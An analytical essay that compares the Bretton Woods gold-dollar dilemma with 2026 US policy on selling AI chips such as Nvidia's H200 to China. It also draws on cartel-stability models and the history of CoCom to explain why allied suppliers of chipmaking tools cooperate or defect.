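The Bretton Woods system, under which most Western countries fixed their exchange rates from the 1940s until 1971, is the best-known example of a monetary regime with conflicting aims. The United States wanted other countries to hold large amounts of dollars and to trust its promise to exchange those dollars for gold. Each additional dollar held abroad served the first aim but made the promise harder to keep.

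American policy on chips for China has a similar problem. Some officials want Chinese companies to depend on American chips, which requires selling to them, while others want to preserve the compute gap, which requires holding chips back. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule meant to do both.

### The dollar's link to gold

Delegates from 44 countries agreed on the system at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Members other than the United States would keep their currencies within 1% of a fixed dollar price. The US Treasury would sell gold to foreign governments and central banks, but not to private holders of dollars, at $35 an ounce, the price President Roosevelt had set in 1934.

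Governments needed more reserves as trade grew. Mines could not supply enough gold at the official price, which stayed at $35 an ounce while American consumer prices roughly tripled between 1934 and 1971. Central banks therefore held more and more dollars, which also earned interest. They received these dollars because Americans spent, lent and invested more abroad than they earned there.

Robert Triffin, a Belgian-born economist at Yale, described the resulting dilemma in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* (1960). If the United States stopped supplying dollars, other countries would run short of reserves and might restrict trade to protect those they had. If it kept supplying them, foreign claims would outgrow the American gold stock, and holders would start to doubt that they could all be paid. American official statistics, rounded here to the nearest billion dollars, show how far this went:

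| End of year | US gold stock | Dollar claims of foreign governments and central banks | All liquid dollar claims of foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18 | 11 | 21 |
| 1967 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 1970 | 11 | 24 | 47 |
| 1971 | 10 | 51 | 68 |

In 1960 the Treasury had about 86 cents in gold for each dollar foreigners held. By 1970 it had 23 cents. Even if the country had lost no gold, the growth of foreign claims would have reduced the figure to 38 cents.

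### The London Gold Pool

Private investors could not buy gold from the Treasury, so they bought it in London, and in October 1960 they pushed the price there to about $40. A gap that wide was dangerous, because a central bank could buy gold in Washington at $35 and sell it in London at a profit.

In November 1961 eight central banks formed the London Gold Pool to hold the market price close to $35. They committed $270 million in gold between them:

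| Member | Contribution ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 135 | 50% |
| West Germany | 30 | 11% |
| Britain, France and Italy | 25 each | 9% each |
| Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland | 10 each | 4% each |

The Bank of England traded on the pool's behalf. In its first years the pool bought more gold than it sold, partly because the Soviet Union was selling. Private demand then rose, and the members began to lose gold defending a promise that only the United States had made.

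France stopped contributing to the gold pool in June 1967. President de Gaulle had objected for years that the monetary system let Americans pay for foreign goods and companies with their own currency. The United States took over France's share, raising its own to 59%. The public learned of the withdrawal in November, the same month Britain devalued the pound. From the devaluation until mid-March 1968, the pool lost about $3 billion in gold, eleven times its original commitment, including nearly $400 million on 14 March alone. Britain closed the London market the next day at the United States' request, and on 17 March the members announced they would stop selling gold to private buyers.

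Central banks could still exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, but the United States discouraged them from doing so. West Germany, which relied on American troops for its defence, had already promised in 1967 not to convert its dollars. The official price lasted three more years, largely because the biggest creditors did not exchange their dollars for gold.

In May 1971 West Germany let its currency float rather than keep buying dollars. On 15 August President Nixon closed the "gold window", the Treasury's offer to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. He also froze wages and prices for 90 days and put a 10% surcharge on imports. Governments tried to restore fixed rates that December, with gold at $38 an ounce, but the main currencies were floating by March 1973.

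### Whether the design or American policy was to blame

If Triffin was right, the system would have failed under almost any American government. Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant disagreed in *The Dollar and World Liquidity* (1966). They compared the United States to a bank that takes short-term deposits from foreigners and makes long-term investments abroad. No bank holds enough cash to pay all its depositors at once, so they argued that a falling ratio of gold to claims did not show that the country was living beyond its means.

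The economic historian Michael Bordo mostly blames American inflation. Consumer prices rose by less than 2% in 1965 and by almost 6% in 1970, as the government paid for the Vietnam War and new social programmes and the Federal Reserve kept credit loose. Countries that kept their currencies fixed to the dollar had to accept this inflation at home or buy ever more dollars, and West Germany in particular didn't want to do either.

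American governments also had other options that they chose not to use. Doubling the price of gold would have doubled the dollar value of the gold stock, but it would have rewarded France and the gold-mining countries while penalising allies who had agreed to hold dollars. Raising interest rates would have slowed the outflow but risked a recession before the 1972 election.

The timing supports Bordo, because the system lasted another eleven years after foreign claims exceeded the gold stock in 1960, and the worst losses came after inflation had risen. But Triffin's mechanism explains why there was so little gold behind each dollar when inflation rose. A regime with conflicting aims can evidently last a long time if its main member manages them carefully, but the conflict leaves it less room for mistakes.

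### The same conflict with chips

American controls since 2018 have aimed to sustain the US lead in advanced chips and in the computing and AI applications that use them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Selling American chips to China is meant instead to keep Chinese developers dependent on a product that Washington can later withhold.

The comparison with gold is imperfect because nobody has a right to buy chips. The United States can stop selling them without breaking a promise like the one it broke in 1971, when it stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. But it can't take back chips it has already sold, so each sale immediately has its full effect on the compute gap, while any benefit from dependence comes later and is uncertain.

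Some simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *A* be the compute inside the regime, *B* the compute available to China, and *x* the amount sold. Let *φ* be the share of *x* that buyers inside the regime would otherwise have received, and *δ* the share that only replaces chips China would have made for itself. After the sale, the compute gap is:

(*A* − *φx*) / (*B* + (1 − *δ*)*x*)

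Take the invented figures used earlier for the compute gap, with *A* at 8, *B* at 1, and governments that would give up the controls once the ratio fell to two. The largest sale that keeps the ratio at two or above is then:

| | Sales replace no Chinese chips (*δ* = 0) | Sales replace Chinese chips for half their amount (*δ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No other buyer goes without (*φ* = 0) | 3 | 6 |
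| Every chip sold comes from another buyer (*φ* = 1) | 2 | 3 |

Advocates of selling tend to think that *φ* is low and *δ* is high. Their opponents think the reverse.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the most prominent advocate of sales. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

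One argument for selling widely is that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Chinese demand is large. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to comply with the controls. Their combined list price was over $35 billion.

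Sales to China add to Nvidia's research budget only if the company could not have sold the same factory output elsewhere. In 2026 it often could. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how Nvidia responded in March when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of the H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute. Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. The argument that Chinese sales fund Nvidia's research would be much stronger if factories had spare capacity.

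Another argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps developers there using Nvidia's software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with its own tools, chiefly a system called CUDA, and moving to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep using CUDA, fewer of them will improve the software for Chinese chips. This is probably the best reason to sell, because a software community is harder to rebuild than a sales contract. But the dependence is useful to the US government only if it might cut off the supply, and Chinese buyers have known since October 2022 that it might, so they have reason to prepare alternatives even while they buy.

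Sales might also slow Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on six unnamed sources, that Huang largely persuaded President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of this. Sales would have this effect only if Chinese chipmakers lacked buyers. If they already sell everything they can make, as prices in China suggest, an imported chip adds to China's compute without displacing a Chinese one. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

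The White House had a further reason, which is hard to reconcile with this one. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Lutnick about reports that officials had approved H200 sales partly because they thought Huawei was catching up. The officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, although Huawei's system used 384 processors and Nvidia's used 72. If Huawei's products were equivalent, selling the H200 would give away little, but it would also create little dependence. The prices Chinese buyers pay for Nvidia servers suggest that they don't consider the products equivalent, although a general shortage of compute would also push those prices up.

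### The case for withholding

The direct argument against selling chips to China is that sales give it compute it would otherwise lack. According to Reuters, Chinese chips have yet to match the H200's capabilities, which make it useful for training models. CNAS adds that American officials cannot reliably tell who uses a chip after export. Even if civilian companies kept every chip they bought, their purchases would free other chips for the army or the security services.

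The administration replied that the chips on offer were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). This limits buyers, but they can make up for slower chips by installing more of them, which requires more electricity and more complicated networks. It is therefore hard to estimate the compute gap from the age of the chips without also knowing how many are sold.

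At a House committee hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses rejected the fear that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but still warned about giving it wider access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). These positions are consistent, because if the US lead depends on compute, the United States has reason to be careful about giving China more of it.

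CNAS's main argument is about the 2026 chip shortage. Electricity for data centres had been the bottleneck for AI companies, but by early 2026 many of them named chip supply instead. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100% from the end of that year. TSMC had sold all its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. Rental prices for the H100, a chip from 2023, were higher than several years earlier, although prices for ageing chips normally fall.

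Manufacturers had not expected this. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, because they had lost money on excess capacity after the pandemic and doubted that demand for AI would last. A new factory takes two to four years to build. High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage because each gigabyte uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

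In the notation above, *φ* was probably closer to 1 than to 0 for 2026, and it should fall as new factories open. Nvidia's decision in March shows that the H200 and Vera Rubin compete for some of the same resources. CNAS goes somewhat too far in concluding that every chip exported to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies, which would make *φ* equal to 1. The H200 uses an older TSMC process than Vera Rubin does, so a factory cannot simply swap one for the other, and exporting a chip that has already left the factory uses no further capacity.

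### The rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put his decision into effect on 15 January.

The rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance limit is more than four times the 4,800 that BIS set in October 2022. The H200 falls well below both limits, with a performance a little under 16,000 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a performance slightly under 21,000, so BIS seems to have drawn the line with that chip in mind. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS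 published the rule, which prevents companies from designing new products to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800.

An exporter who wants case-by-case review must certify several things:

- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the exports will not delay any American customer's order;
- production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
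- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of each shipment in the United States before export.

Without these certifications, the presumption of denial applies again.

The 50% cap applies to each product separately. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American users, it could send 1 million to China, and AMD would have its own allowance for the MI325X. Purchases from past years appear to count, so an old product that American companies bought in large numbers has a large allowance even after those companies have switched to better chips. The cap keeps China behind in each permitted chip, but the overall compute gap also depends on newer chips that China is not allowed to buy and on chips it makes itself.

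Supply certification deals directly with the shortage, but it is hard to check. Officials would have to know what Nvidia would have ordered from TSMC if Nvidia had no Chinese customers, and the evidence comes from Nvidia, which wants the licence. Nvidia switched capacity to Vera Rubin in March, which suggests that production for China had been using resources that American customers wanted.

### The government's share of the revenue

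The US government takes a 25% payment on H200 sales to China. An August 2025 arrangement gave it 15% of what Nvidia and AMD earned in China from two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The newer arrangement collects a tariff on imports instead. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and that the tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

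The January rule makes this detour necessary because it allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. The required laboratory tests must also take place in the United States.

When the government takes a percentage of chip sales, it gains financially from the same sales that its security officials want to limit. So far the amounts are small. On the $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, a 25% tariff on the full price would bring in $600 million. The greater effect is probably political, since a president can present each sale as a payment to the country. Roll Call (2026) quoted Trump doing so in its report on a chip-export bill.

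### What Nvidia sold and what Beijing let in

BIS had approved 879,868 chips for export by 11 May 2026, according to a House committee report cited in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The approvals covered 21 applications, which had asked for more than 3.4 million chips. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

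An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the approved quantity was more than seventeen times the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India or Poland through 2027. In under two years, American policy had gone from planning to limit sales to friendly countries to licensing far larger sales to the country the controls targeted.

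Deliveries lagged behind US approvals, however. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Beijing required the companies to keep most of their American allowance, up to about 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

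By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, because Beijing had not approved large imports. The January policy allowed the chips to go there because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing still considered them outside the mainland.

The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Divided among that many chips, $2.4 billion is $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs. Sales before August were minimal, so earlier quarters cannot explain the difference. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded the revenue from most of these chips, or the estimate is too high. Either way, chips in a warehouse serve neither American aim, because nobody writes software for them and the manufacturing capacity used to make them is gone. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip stored for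 six months loses about a fifth of its speed relative to the newest model.

Beijing also decided how companies should use the chips it let in. The Information reported that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, and that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. For inference, or running finished models, Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors. China would use American chips for training, where its own were weakest, and reserve the large and growing inference market for its own manufacturers. This is a bad deal for Washington because the sales add to China's training compute without creating much of the dependence that was supposed to justify them.

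Beijing had reacted similarly to the H20. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The American licences were still valid.

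### Divisions in Washington

Kress was in charge because Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The affair made public an existing dispute within the administration.

Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. Their sources say Lutnick's Commerce Department delayed each time. At the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer favoured the restrictions. Lutnick warned that the restrictions would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

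Bessent also criticised Commerce in public. BIS belongs to that department, so officials elsewhere could win the president's agreement and still wait for a rule to appear. They eventually got around this with a rule setting new limits on remote access to chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, took the wording to mean that Commerce had acted against its will.

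Trump did not settle the argument. Hours after the rule came out, he said he understood "both sides" and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The two countries had a fragile trade truce, and Trump was about to meet President Xi. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that their summit in Shenzhen left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

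Bessent and Lutnick seem to have differed less over whether to sell chips than over diversion, remote access and how much Chinese anger to risk. Neither publicly called for an end to licensed H200 sales. On 20 November Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, since "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

Congress has taken a harder line. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip exports that the White House opposed. Legislators added it to the annual defence bill in July. Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or weaken it, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Their position worsened after Huang's resignation. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on exports to China, according to *China's access to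 Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026).

Huang was back as chief executive by the end of November, after Trump vouched for him. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes calls from both parties for tighter limits in response. Huang answered questions from two House committees on 1 December and was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later, according to *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026). On the day of the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them would ban sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

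Such a ban would write an upper limit into law but let BIS keep deciding on H200 sales. A statute is harder to reverse than a licensing policy, so Chinese buyers and Nvidia would have less reason to wait for a better offer. BIS could also no longer use Blackwell sales as a concession in trade talks.

### When the two aims can coexist

Selling chips and keeping them scarce are compatible if some volume of sales is large enough to keep Chinese developers working mainly on American chips, but small enough to keep the compute gap above the level at which governments would give up the controls. The arithmetic above gives the upper limit on sales. Nobody has a good estimate of the lower limit, which depends on how much code developers write for each kind of chip.

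In 2026, there may have been no volume of chip sales large enough to make China dependent on American chips without doing the United States more harm than good. Chips were in short supply, so each sale to China hurt American buyers more, and unmet demand in China meant that imports displaced few Chinese chips. Both lowered the amount the United States could sell before the harm outweighed the benefit. Beijing's preference for Chinese processors in inference raised the amount needed to create dependence, since even large sales have little effect when the Chinese government reserves most of the work for its own industry.

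The policy therefore works as its supporters intend only if the buyer's government cooperates. Beijing did not, and its import limits were much tighter than the American export limits. BIS had approved the export of almost 880,000 chips when Beijing was reportedly considering letting in fewer than 200,000. The small sales of 2026 therefore don't show that Washington can keep to its own limit when Chinese companies are free to buy and Nvidia is eager to sell.

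The controls are stable if the United States chooses a volume between the two limits and keeps to it under that kind of pressure. This requires a single policy that Commerce, the Treasury and the president will all follow, and a way to count the chips that reach China. More factory capacity would help, because sales to China would then take fewer chips from American buyers. In the numerical example, ending the shortage raises the largest safe sale from 2 to 3 even if Chinese chipmakers lose no customers. But Nvidia would also have more chips to sell, and so a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell them to China.

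## Why supplier countries keep or break ranks

The United States alone could not keep China from making frontier chips, even with one settled policy. It needs the Dutch government to restrict sales of ASML's lithography machines and Japan to restrict sales of Tokyo Electron's tools. It also needs South Korea and Taiwan to keep advanced memory and chipmaking services from Chinese chip developers. Each of these countries gives up sales by cooperating and could earn more by selling to China while the others held back.

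Economists know this problem from cartels, groups of sellers that agree to restrict supply to raise prices. The supplier states withhold goods from one customer for security reasons, but the temptation to cheat is much the same.

### When a coalition of suppliers is stable

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues defined two kinds of cartel stability in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983). A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In their model, outsiders earn more than members because they sell at the cartel's high price without cutting their own output.

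Security works in a similar way. Suppose five countries can each withhold chipmaking tools from a rival, at a cost of 3 in lost sales. All five benefit from the rival's weakness, including any that keep selling to it:

| Countries withholding | Security benefit to every country | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
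| 4 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | – |

A coalition of three is stable. A member's payoff would drop from 6 to 5 if it left, and an outsider's would drop from 9 to 8 if it joined. If all five countries took part, the three members would do better and the other two would do no worse, but that coalition would not last because any country could get 11 by leaving. Having no coalition is also stable, since the first country to withhold its tools would lose 2.

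The harm to security when one country abandons the controls depends on what that country makes. Japan could undo much of the Dutch ban on immersion scanners by selling its own, but it makes no EUV machines. A strong ban at one stage of chipmaking also gives countries that supply other stages an excuse to sell. If China cannot make frontier chips without EUV machines, Japan may see little point in also withholding the tools that coat the wafers.

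### The cost of slow detection

A country that breaks the rules can often sell for some time before the others react. Let *C* now be its profit in each period from complying, *D* its profit from cheating while the others comply, and *P* its profit once they punish it. These profits include the value its government puts on security. Let *w* be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It is less than 1, partly because people prefer money sooner and partly because the arrangement may end anyway.

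Complying forever is worth *C*/(1 − *w*). Cheating once and then suffering punishment forever is worth *D* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Complying is at least as good if:

*w* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*)

If the country earns profits of 100 from complying, 130 from cheating and 80 under punishment, it will comply only if it gives future profits a weight of at least 30/50, or 0.60. At exactly that weight, both choices are worth 250.

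If the others take three periods to notice, the cheat earns 130 three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes *w*³ ≥ 0.60, so *w* must be at least 0.84. If detection takes ten periods, *w* must be at least 0.95.

Political uncertainty makes this harder. With interest at 5% and a 15% chance in each period that the controls will end for some other reason, *w* is 0.85/1.05, or 0.81. That is high enough to deter cheating if the others notice it at once, but not if they take three periods to notice. Political disputes in the United States can therefore weaken Dutch or Japanese compliance even if nobody in those governments has changed their view of China.

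### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno compare the two in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025).

CoCom's members were the United States, Japan and most NATO countries. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to seventeen. The members never signed a treaty, because some governments did not want to draw attention to their discrimination against Soviet trade. Their officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

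The system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members kept to a narrow list of militarily important goods. The American list then grew. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Defense Department, argued for controlling know-how as well as products. Since civilian and military factories use much of the same know-how, this affected far more trade. The department drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of critical technology, and Washington pressed its partners to follow. In the 1980s Washington still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

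American presidents also used the controls to reward or punish Soviet behaviour, for instance by tightening them after the invasion of Afghanistan. State Department officials sometimes wanted to relax them to help arms talks. Exporters complained about this "light switch" diplomacy, which made it hard to sign contracts.

Exceptions also weakened the system. A member could ask to sell a listed item if it could show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too, and some ignored the rules.

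In the most famous CoCom violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. France later defended those sales by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

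Toshiba Machine shipped its machines in the early 1980s, and American investigators linked them to the propellers in 1987. The following year Congress banned the company's products from the United States for three years. With the profits used above, a five-year delay would raise the required weight on the future from 0.60 to 0.90. The French sales mattered as much as the delay, because refusing an order that a competitor would fill would have done nothing for Japan's security.

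Washington could also punish its allies, but doing so strained relations with them. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions that also covered foreign companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Margaret Thatcher said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to carry out their contracts. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* recounts that Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

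It is hard to say how much CoCom achieved. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own programme, and his figure is for the whole lead, not just the part the controls produced. The department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the lead was still well over five years in 1978.

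Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold the country back. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and adopting a new process put the quota at risk.

The members disbanded CoCom in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and is not aimed at any particular country. Members keep a common list of sensitive goods and exchange information about exports, but each government decides for itself what to sell and to whom. Russia has obstructed updates to the list. The United States has therefore pursued its chip controls through separate talks with a few governments.

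### How well the lessons of CoCom fit chips

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history. Lists of controlled goods keep growing, which makes the rules harder to enforce and encourages members to defect. The target obtains much of the technology anyway. And disputes over enforcement damage alliances.

The first lesson fits the Biden years well. Biden's officials promised a "small yard" of controlled technology with a high fence around it, then expanded the controls in 2023 and again in 2024. Lind and Mastanduno expected the controls to keep expanding under Trump. Instead, BIS made H200 licences easier to get in January 2026, and ChinaTalk finds no substantive update to the controls on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024. A president who wants trade deals can evidently stop this expansion for a while.

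The easing of American controls brings back CoCom's problem with exceptions. The Dutch government has to justify ASML's lost sales at home while Nvidia holds American licences to sell hundreds of thousands of chips to China. Trade talks create a similar problem, because an ally that adopts a control at Washington's request may later see Washington trade away its own. In 2025 the administration restricted exports of chip-design software to China and reversed the decision within months, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals.

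The lesson about porous controls applies less well today because fewer countries can supply the critical equipment. The Soviet Union could get advanced milling machines from more than one country, while China has only one possible source of EUV machines. Chipmaking tools also need constant support from their makers, so a supplier keeps some control over a machine after selling it. Toshiba had no such control over the machines at the Leningrad shipyard. But China is much better than the Soviet Union was at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it, so it gains more from each machine that gets through.

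Conditions for cooperation between allies are mostly worse than in CoCom's time. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Soviet forces threatened Western Europe directly, but China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once. Washington announced its chip controls before its partners announced theirs, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile ASML's older lithography machines.

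Narrow chokepoints reduce the number of countries that have to cooperate, while trade with China increases what each of them gives up by cooperating. The chokepoint probably matters more for EUV machines, but trade may well matter more for etching and deposition tools, which several countries make.

### What each supplier gives up

| Supplier | Business in China | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About a fifth of ASML's revenue | EUV machines and the more advanced immersion scanners |
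| Japan | Over 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 |
| South Korea | Large memory factories owned by Samsung and SK Hynix | Its firms follow American rules |
| Taiwan | 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 | TSMC follows American rules; since June 2025 exporters need a licence to supply Huawei or SMIC |

The Netherlands controls the most important stage of the supply chain but has the weakest reasons of its own to cooperate. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to their restrictions only "under significant duress". When American officials criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for immersion lithography machines, the Dutch government declined to get involved.

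Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has been building up its armed forces, so it gains more security from the controls. It still tries to limit the harm to itself. Its rules do not name China, and it resisted Washington's request to restrict chemicals, a major Japanese export.

South Korea has passed no chip controls of its own, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Samsung and SK Hynix cut their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American law. In return, the Biden administration gave both companies, as well as TSMC, waivers to keep supplying their Chinese factories with controlled equipment. SK Hynix's chairman had said the company could not recover if it gave up the Chinese market. The waivers weakened the embargo, but without them Seoul would have had far more reason to oppose it.

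Taiwan fears Chinese economic retaliation and a conflict between the United States and China fought on its territory. TSMC earns much more from American customers than from Chinese ones, so it has a strong commercial reason to comply with the controls. The disagreements are about details. In June 2026, two American senators asked for tighter rules to stop TSMC and similar companies from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries, according to *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026).

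### How American threats replace consent

South Korea's case shows how much the United States can achieve with the foreign direct product rule, even without an ally's agreement. In October 2023 BIS went further and claimed jurisdiction over some advanced lithography equipment if it contained any American content.

In the five-country example, three countries withhold their tools and two keep selling. If the United States could threaten every outsider with a loss of slightly more than 2, the fourth and fifth countries would also do better by joining, and Washington would never have to carry out the threat. Biden's officials used such a threat, warning allies that they might apply the harshest available restrictions if Tokyo Electron and ASML kept supplying China. But they were reluctant to follow through because of the diplomatic damage.

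Threats lose force over time if foreign companies respond by removing American parts from their products. Foreign satellite makers did so after the United States tightened its export rules, and American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. ASML could not do this quickly because its American subsidiary, Cymer, makes light sources for its machines. Replacing them would take years of engineering, though each new threat gives ASML more reason to do it.

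### Servicing the machines already in China

The main dispute in 2026 was about machines that China already owned. China has imported hundreds of immersion lithography machines from the Netherlands, according to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) by the Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that supports tighter controls. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may.

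ChinaTalk reports that toolmakers keep engineers at the factories full time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without those engineers. It also reports that servicing brings in as much as 25% of a toolmaker's income. For ASML, that 25% cannot all come from China, because its entire Chinese business is only about a fifth of its revenue.

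A ban might achieve less than those experts expect. Most of the service engineers in China are Chinese, and the factories could hire them directly. Parts would be a bigger problem. The lasers in immersion machines wear out, and replacements usually come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply a substitute. ChinaTalk says nobody really knows how this would turn out, but expects China to have much more trouble keeping lithography going than etching or deposition.

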